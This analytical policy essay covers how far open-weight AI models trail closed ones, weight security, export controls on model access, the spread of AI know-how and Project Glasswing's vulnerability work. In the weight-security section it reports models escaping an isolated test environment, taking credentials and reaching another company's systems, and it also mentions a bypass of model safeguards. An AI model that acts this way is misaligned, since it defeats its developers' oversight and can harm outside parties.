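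Ordinary access may not reveal a model's most dangerous abilities. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions of the American models have. If those safeguards block requests for exploits, other developers have few such answers to learn from. We cannot tell from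 the test scores alone whether Moonshot distilled those models.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ mainly in their tests and in their criteria for when one model has caught up with another.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test was lenient, because Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. Requiring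 it to have the higher score outright would raise the lag to six months. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their best models.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today reported that this made it roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including mathematics, software engineering and hacking. It combined the results using a method adapted from exam marking that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Two of the benchmarks were private, so developers could not have tuned their models on them, which probably explains part of the difference from Epoch's figure. CAISI also judged a single model, while Epoch used whichever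 open-weight model was best on each day.

AISI measured only hacking ability. In July 2026 it reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Its first test had 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as one released five months earlier.

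AISI's second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. This puts V4 Pro more than seven months behind on a long attack, compared with five months on short hacking tasks and about eight on CAISI's mixture of tests. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few.

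The newest results also show a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (October 2026) ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

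*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports, however, that K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on a general index when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Unlike a comparison on release day, an average over time such as Epoch's includes this waiting period.

| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Lag |
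|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI | 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
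| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The estimates do not show a steady trend. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for the whole period, because each benchmark is designed for the models of its time. Once open and closed models both score near the top of an old test, for example, the gap seems to vanish even if it remains on harder work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports index scores but also compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which has no upper limit. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate of 4.4 months is close to Epoch's.

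These lags limit what a developer can achieve by keeping one model's weights private. Even if nobody steals the weights, other actors get an equally capable model a few months later. A theft on release day would therefore give them the capability sooner by about the length of the lag, and a theft before release by somewhat more. Stopping distillation could achieve more, because it might slow the open-weight developers and lengthen the lag.

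Models that trail the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Security standards for weights

In 2024 the think tank RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, based on who might try to steal them. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop the most capable states even when they make a theft their top priority. RAND considered the fifth level out of reach for AI companies at the time.

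No law requires these levels. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) compares the main American, European and Chinese rules on AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights but lets them choose the level of protection. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful models, and the EU gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A voluntary European code from 2025 is more specific and requires companies that sign it to plan for threats from insiders and from non-state outside attackers.

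The European code exempts any model that is less capable than one the public can download. This is sensible, because a thief could simply download the better model. But at the current lag between frontier and downloadable models, a new model could qualify for the exemption within a year of its release. Strict security is therefore most useful for new or unreleased models. It also has to cover every developer at the frontier, because a thief can target the least secure company that has the capability. The MTCR has the same weakness, since its strictness depends on its least careful licensing office.

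RAND's levels rank human attackers, but in July 2026 AI models got out of a test environment by themselves. OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, on systems it believed were isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's weak isolation and its decision to reduce the safeguards, rather than any intention of the models. The models did not steal weights, but the case shows that a developer can be wrong about how well it has isolated its systems.

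### From controlling copies to controlling access

The United States first put model weights under export control in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it.

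Used alone, the compute threshold would soon have missed models as capable as those it covered. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Six months later Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index after training with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and GPT-5 did better than either model with less compute than Grok 4, so this comparison exaggerates the usual rate of progress.

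The law behind the rule, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, remained in force after the rule was withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to send Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter requires a particular company to get a licence for something that would not otherwise need one, much as the MTCR's catch-all rule does for unlisted parts. Anthropic now needed a licence before providing its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Reports suggest that someone had found a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking ability.

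The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Apart from them, only approved American institutions could use that model. On 1 July, 19 days after the order, Fable 5 returned to international users with tighter safeguards.

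According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators regarded this as the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to a running model. American officials had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export. But a rule covering only copies of the weights would not have addressed the problem, because Anthropic was not sending its weights abroad. A foreign user who got past the safeguards could have used the models' hacking ability without having the weights. Restricting access also makes distillation harder.

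Access to a model is in some ways easier to control than a missile part. MTCR members must rely on a buyer's promise about how it will use an item, and they cannot get the item back if the buyer breaks that promise. A company that sells access can watch what its customers do and cut them off within minutes.

### The dispute over the June order

Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a hostile actor could do serious damage to financial systems and infrastructure with a model like Mythos 5 if its safeguards failed. But they argue that the United States cannot prevent this with export controls, because users will turn to foreign and open-weight models. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that customers could run it anywhere. Japan's leading AI company advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many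 models, the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026.

This evidence is stronger on trade than on security. Most of the growth on OpenRouter must have come before the order, and traffic depends on price as well as ability. A hacker also could not have replaced the restricted models with GLM-5.2. In AISI's tests it matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, and AISI had recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since then. No open-weight model reached the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks until Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 145 days after the order. If the government had kept the order in force, it might therefore have denied some foreign users that capability for nearly five months.

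That is an upper estimate, because foreign users could also have turned to other closed models. The order restricted people by nationality, which is a poor indicator of who is dangerous. An American criminal could have exploited the same weakness in the safeguards, while the foreigners who lost access included businesses and governments in allied countries, some of which wanted the models for defence. The withdrawal was more useful as a pause for repairs, since Fable 5 came back with better safeguards. Such a pause would not need to depend on nationality.

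The argument for controlling access is that it gives defenders time to prepare, and that a government can lift the control when it no longer helps. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed ones. If attackers could freely use the most capable models as soon as they were released, defenders would have no head start. Anthropic had already followed this reasoning in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Such a control can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last for years, provided that defenders still have access.

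Withdrawing access also gives other countries a reason to stop depending on American models. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with GPS. Because the United States could deny the service in a crisis, Europe, Russia and China paid tens of billions of dollars for their own satellite systems. Replacing an American model takes much less effort, because a user can download a Chinese one the same day. A country that switches depends on China instead, at least for updates. China could restrict its companies' future models but not take back those already published.

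American encryption controls in the 1990s failed for a different reason. The methods spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely given up the restrictions by 2000. Open-weight models spread the same way, but a closed model does not, as long as its developer keeps its weights secure. The encryption case is therefore better evidence against trying to control published weights than against controlling access.

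The United States also allows its own companies to publish weights. Mozilla reports that the government debated banning this in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo, which matched Fable 5 on Raschka's general index. Less than six months after the government had required a licence to give foreigners access to Fable 5, they could download an American model with a similar overall score. Ergo may well be worse at hacking, since general scores are a poor guide to hacking ability. But banning American releases would not have stopped the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that was more capable overall. Without China's cooperation, a supplier regime for weights would leave out the most important outside supplier, as the MTCR did when China sold missiles to Saudi Arabia.

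### Open-weight models and the Scud

The MTCR's founders regarded the Scud as already too widespread to contain, and tried to keep countries from getting anything better. Governments can do little about today's open-weight models either. Both the American rule of 2025 and the European code exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight one. Controls can still restrict models more capable than that.

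North Korea took about 25 years to get from an enlarged Scud to an intercontinental missile, so suppliers had decades in which withholding better technology could make a difference. The best open-weight model, by contrast, improves every few months. Any capability that governments protect today will probably soon be below the level they have given up on controlling, unless open-weight developers slow down or stop publishing their models.

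Governments could also reduce the number of Scuds by scrapping them, and a country that fired its missiles had to build or buy more. With model weights, inspectors could never know that they had found every copy, and running a model does not use it up.

After a model's weights are published, controls on computing power can still limit how many copies an actor runs at once, but only while running the model takes more hardware than the actor can easily buy or rent.

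## Controls on algorithmic know-how

Someone who copies a model's weights can use that model but does not learn how to train a better one. That takes know-how, only part of which is written down. The rest is tacit skill, which people usually learn by working alongside someone who has it. Governments can classify documents and prosecute people who leak them, but they have less control over tacit skill, although it also spreads more slowly.

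India's cryogenic engine suggests that skill is harder to get than hardware, since India may have received most of the Russian technology and still needed two decades to develop the engine. But suppliers were also refusing to sell India hardware, so this case doesn't show how much of the delay came from a lack of skill and how much from a lack of hardware. Gas centrifuges and encryption software allow a clearer comparison.

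### Gas centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs. The Soviet Union perfected a simple design in 1953 with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. The scientists were released in 1956 and went home remembering its principles, and by the end of 1957 the design had reached the United States, West Germany and the Netherlands. The US Atomic Energy Commission hired one of the scientists, Gernot Zippe, to rebuild the machine, and released his reports to the public between 1958 and 1960.

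In 1960 the United States persuaded other Western countries to classify their centrifuge research, but reports on it were already circulating. The National Security Archive notes that secrecy also did not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, from stealing newer designs in 1975.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. According to his chapter in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), 20 countries acquired centrifuges, and 17 of them began with small, simple machines. Fourteen developed these without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons.

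Programmes without assistance took 25 months on average, give or take 11, to get a simple centrifuge ready for mass production. The American and British teams that started in 1960 knew almost nothing about centrifuges, never had more than 15 technical staff and needed about 15 months. The slowest programme, Australia's, took almost six years with three to six people.

Mass-producing centrifuges was easier than developing them. The British hired unskilled workers, including milkmen, to make parts on an assembly line, and powered their first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers. About 5,000 simple centrifuges can enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. At the price a German company charged in 1959, they would cost less than $10 million in 2012 dollars.

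These figures probably make the task look somewhat too easy. Kemp's list of 20 countries includes Libya, although according to the chapter Libya's programme never succeeded. Many of the others, such as Sweden, Japan and Australia, were industrial countries, so their speed is weak evidence about poorer ones. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* quotes an early official estimate that a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would take about eight years and need help from a more advanced one. Almost all the independent programmes that began after 1960 also had some indirect help, from Zippe's reports.

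Other researchers think that a lack of skill and poor organisation still cause long delays. The political scientist Jacques Hymans wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012 that all seven countries that launched nuclear weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had built a bomb, and they took about 17 years. These figures are consistent with Kemp's 25 months, because a centrifuge prototype is only an early step towards a bomb. The later projects also faced supplier controls and a treaty against nuclear weapons, so the figures cannot show how much of the delay came from poor management.

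Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, using Khan's network as evidence, that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed proliferation. Khan's plans were incomplete and described a difficult design that its European developers had already abandoned. They did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan gave up a simpler machine to pursue this one and took six years to develop it, compared with an average of two for independent programmes. Khan later sold the design to Libya and Iran, which had similar trouble.

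Iran's case also shows how small the missing skill can be. Iran had all the materials it needed, but many of its centrifuges became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that the engineers did not know why at first but eventually traced the problem to the technicians' work.

Kemp also thinks Khan's plans probably slowed Pakistan down, and credits foreign help with speeding up only two programmes, in Iraq and South Africa, both of which had help from experienced German engineers. Kemp and Montgomery mostly agree about the past but disagree about future programmes. Kemp thinks a country can avoid these delays by developing the simple machine itself. Montgomery argues that countries look for foreign help because they lack confidence in their own industry, and that this exposes them to detection. American and British intelligence knew by 2000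 that Khan was supplying Libya, but the United States learned of the Soviet Union's centrifuge plants only about 34 years after the first large one opened.

Even Kemp told MIT News that knowing how to run a research programme is still hard, and he thinks this held back Libya and possibly Iraq. The history suggests that getting written methods stopped being the main obstacle once the United States had published them, and that a well-run team could then learn the necessary skill in about two years. A badly run programme could take far longer or fail.

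Kemp still sees some use for export controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), they limit the spread of more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and they can add to the difficulties of a government that already struggles to organise research.

### Encryption software

Encryption is closer to purely written know-how, because anyone who can copy a program can use it without understanding it. Until 1996 the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. American companies sold weaker versions of their software abroad, including web browsers with much shorter keys, which are easier to guess.

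In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread to other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's code as a book in 1995, and people abroad could scan it or type it in.

By the late 1990s the controls had many opponents. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shopping needed strong encryption everywhere. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the controls on publishing source code violated free speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to sell consumer encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single review. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) describes this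 liberalisation as the outcome of a decades-long debate.

While they lasted, the controls weakened the encryption that ordinary foreign users got with their software, but a determined user could get stronger encryption for free. Controls that affect ordinary users but not determined ones don't help a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from a few determined actors.

### How AI methods spread

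Running a finished model takes little skill, as with encryption software. Training a frontier model takes much more, because engineers have to make many parts work together and find out why some fail, as they do when building centrifuges.

Much of the written knowledge is public. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that researchers developed deep neural networks, on which today's models depend, between the 1960s and the 1980s, but that these networks reached their current capability only with recent graphics chips. The basic method was therefore public for decades before anyone had enough computing power to get today's results from it. Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, and companies that release open-weight models often describe how they trained them, as DeepSeek did with V3.

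Employees take their skills with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, for example. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees may also take documents. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with two Chinese companies.

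Developers can also work out a method once they know it exists. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, 130 days later and published its method. Outsiders cannot tell how much DeepSeek worked out alone and how much it learned from o1's answers, which would be a form of distillation. Regardless, keeping the method secret gained OpenAI only a few months.

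### Methods that need large amounts of compute

Some methods are of little use to a developer without many chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) divides improvements in training into two kinds. A compute-independent innovation helps about equally in small and large training runs, while a compute-dependent one brings large benefits in a large run but helps little in a small one, or even makes the model worse. The paper measures the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of two means a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same performance.

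They first estimated the gains from published results. They then trained two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They added one innovation at a time and recorded how many steps the modified model needed to match the final performance of the unmodified version. If the modified model never matched it, they compared how long both took to reach the lower level that the modified model achieved.

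| Innovation | Estimated gain | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute-dependent** | | | |
| Transformer (processes all the words of a text at once) | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts (uses only part of the model for each word) | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (relates each word to only some earlier ones) | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
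| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| **Compute-independent** | | | |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (stabilises training) | 1.7 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (moves data more efficiently within the chip) | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention cut training time by about a fifth for the smaller model and a third for the larger one, without reducing the number of calculations.

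The experiments support the distinction only weakly. The larger model had just over twice as many parameters as the smaller one, and both were tiny by current standards. The two compute-dependent innovations harmed the larger model less than the smaller one but improved neither. The combined gain from the compute-independent innovations fell by almost half in the larger model, although they should have helped both models about equally.

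*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides better evidence, although it also relies on extrapolation. The paper estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. Two compute-dependent changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, together account for a 1,309-fold gain. Everything else contributes only the remaining factor of about 2.6.

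*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence. Let T be a developer's training compute and A the quality of its algorithms. In the usual model, capability is A × T, so better algorithms help everyone in proportion. In the extreme version, algorithms help only up to the level that the developer's compute can support, and capability is

C = T × min(A, T).

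Suppose a leading developer has T = 100 and algorithms of quality 100, and a rival with T = 10 steals all its methods. In the usual model, the rival's capability is then 1,000 and the leader's is 10,000. In the extreme version, the rival reaches only 100, the same as it would with algorithms of quality 10, so the rest of the stolen know-how doesn't help it until it gets more chips.

Reality probably lies between the two. The paper also suggests that the historical pattern may have arisen because researchers were scaling up at the time and so found methods that work best at large scale. Developers with few chips would have a reason to look for other methods. A developer also doesn't need the world's largest data centre to benefit from compute-dependent methods. DeepSeek's V3, for example, used a mixture of experts and performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times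 as many chip-hours on better chips.

Chips also help researchers discover new methods. A 2025 study by Barnett, cited in Scher (2026), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to create about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which will succeed takes more compute.

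*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) discusses an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers might predict large-scale results from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest training runs. Josephson, a co-author of Sanderson's study, replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can get. If Josephson is right, some of the most valuable secrets are the results of expensive tests. A departing employee can remember which of twenty ideas worked, and a rival who learns this can avoid testing the other nineteen.

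### Secrecy and export rules

Company secrecy is currently the main control on AI know-how. Developers publish less about their methods than they used to and limit which employees can see them. Because secrecy protects their commercial advantage, they maintain it without government funding or enforcement. But a company may publish a method whenever that suits its business, and secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers and governments to judge how fast AI is progressing.

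Trade-secret law lets prosecutors punish theft, especially theft for the benefit of a foreign government, but it cannot take back what a rival has already learned. It also does not stop employees from using their general skills in a new job, and courts often have to distinguish those skills from a former employer's secrets.

American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. An American company may need a licence before a foreign employee can work on that technology. The rules exempt permanent residents and published research. They matter most for know-how about making advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, since withdrawn, controlled certain model weights but not the methods developers used to train them.

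Such rules would disrupt frontier AI research because the companies doing it employ many foreign researchers. The government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, then exempted the company's own foreign employees two weeks later. Strict limits could also push employees to take their tacit skill to foreign competitors.

### Verifying limits on AI research

Some researchers want governments to go further and agree to stop the most dangerous AI research. Scher, who works at MIRI, supports a temporary halt and asks how each country could check that the others were complying. The paper does not settle which research to ban. It lists 28 possible measures in four groups:

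- Eight would help detect secret projects, for example rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and international search warrants.
- Twelve would apply to known developers, such as resident inspectors and automated reviews of their code.
- Five would check what known AI chips are doing.
- Three would keep existing methods, data and research-capable models from spreading.

Many of these measures have precedents. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and the US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. It lets members demand inspections of any site in another member state at short notice, but no member has ever used this right.

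Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world, so researchers could keep developing many new ideas unnoticed. They would have more trouble using these ideas in a large training run, so Scher proposes that inspectors check large runs on known chips for unfamiliar methods. A country with a large secret data centre could avoid this check too.

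Inspectors would also have to recognise banned research. It is hard to predict what an experiment will lead to, and developers may not want to show their code to inspectors from a rival country. Automated reviews could keep the code private by reporting only violations, but both sides would have to trust that the reviewing AI was competent and that nobody had tampered with it. A government could also misuse the monitoring to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

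An imperfect ban might still be worthwhile, because it would discourage law-abiding researchers and investors. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10 per cent of its previous level. Unlike controls on chips or weights, this would directly reduce the cost-decline factor r. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, hardware improves 1.3-fold, and algorithmic progress is proportional to effort. If effort fell to 10 per cent, r would fall from 3.9 to about 1.45, and a control that raised costs tenfold would add 6.2 years of delay instead of 1.7. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the researchers who carried on might be the most capable and would try the best ideas first.

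More helpfully, Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to monitor. But this approach assumes that people still do most of the research.

### AI that does AI research

AI systems already do part of this work. A report by IFP, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. The report found mixed evidence on whether such help was speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic's tests suggested faster improvement with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

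Stronger evidence came in November from METR, an independent evaluator to which Anthropic had given internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers speed up too.

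The redactions make METR's conclusion harder for outsiders to check, but there is a reasonable case for them. The Atomic Energy Commission published Zippe's reports because it doubted the design's potential, and other countries then used them to build centrifuges. Details of how a company speeds up its research might be similarly useful to its rivals.

If algorithmic efficiency also began to improve twice as fast, an algorithmic gain of threefold a year would become ninefold. With hardware improving 1.3-fold, r would rise from 3.9 to 11.7, and the delay from a tenfold cost increase would fall from 1.7 years to about 11 months. But METR studied how fast one company's best models improve, not how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls for everyone else. As long as Anthropic keeps the new methods secret, they mainly extend its lead. The cost falls faster for others once the methods leak,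 or once other developers have AI systems that can find similar ones.

Such systems would also reduce the need for skilled people. Libya could buy centrifuge designs but could not organise engineers to make them work. A model that can plan experiments, write code and diagnose failures could do some of this work for a group without experts. Tacit skill has so far spread slowly because people have to learn it from one another. If a model has that skill, anyone who copies its weights gets the skill too.

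Scher expects compute to become the only essential input for most AI research once models are capable enough. A group that obtained such a model would still need chips to run it and to test its ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that even a sudden leap in algorithms might bring limited gains until developers had enough training compute to use the new algorithms. If so, chip controls and the security of models that can do research would both become more important as AI took over research.

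## What the time gained has been used for

A delay is useful only if somebody prepares for the capability before it arrives. Karp credits missile controls with giving countries time to prepare, because the surviving programmes advanced slowly enough for neighbours to adjust, especially to the arrival of nuclear weapons. This is hard to test because nobody knows how much of the delay the controls caused. We can be more certain that some governments used the time to build missile defences.

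### Missile defence

By 2012 the United States had interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against a future North Korean ICBM. It was also preparing defences in the Mediterranean and south-eastern Europe against Iran's shorter-range missiles. North Korea had not yet successfully tested a rocket with ICBM potential, so the interceptors were in place several years before the threat they were meant for, although nobody knew how well they would work.

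Karp writes that missile defence and non-proliferation "differ radically in cost". The MTCR has no secretariat, and its members mainly give up sales and officials' time. A Patriot interceptor cost two to five times as much as a Scud and 10 to 25 times as much as a cheap cruise missile. An interceptor can still be worth its price if it saves a power station or a city, but the attacker can afford to fire more missiles than the defender can stop.

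Defences against one country can also alarm others. The interceptors in Alaska were well placed to hit Chinese missiles too, and Chinese strategists considered enlarging their missile force in response. Russia made NATO's missile defence system its main dispute with the West. Because many missile defence parts are on the MTCR's control list, the regime can also hinder allies who want to build defences.

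Software is cheaper to defend in one respect, because a developer can write a fix once and copy it to every user for almost nothing, while an interceptor destroys at most one missile.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give software developers time to write such fixes. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected similar models to spread before long, so it kept this one from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free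 use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. In October, Anthropic put the total for April to July at 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Both figures count the flaws found, whether or not they were repaired.

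The clearest example of repair is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Outsiders cannot see most other partners' repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only Anthropic's work on open-source software, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without announcing it.

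For open-source software, Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on its dashboard.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report, in some cases without a review | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
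| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In May the share was 14 per cent, or 75 of 530 serious flaws. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because the 12 per cent figure includes minor flaws and many reports only a few weeks old.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, according to KIberblick. The dashboard's broader count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put that count at 421 in September, so it rose by 208 in about eight weeks.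 At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458 flaws.

Maintainers may not need to fix all the reported flaws. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, received reports of five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities from Mythos Preview. Only one was real, and its severity was low.

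The main bottleneck was people's capacity to fix flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy access to, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic had offered free use of its model worth 25 times what it donated to open-source security, although the model was already finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. AI can also write patches, but The Hacker News cites tests by two security companies showing that such patches can introduce new flaws.

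### How soon other developers caught up

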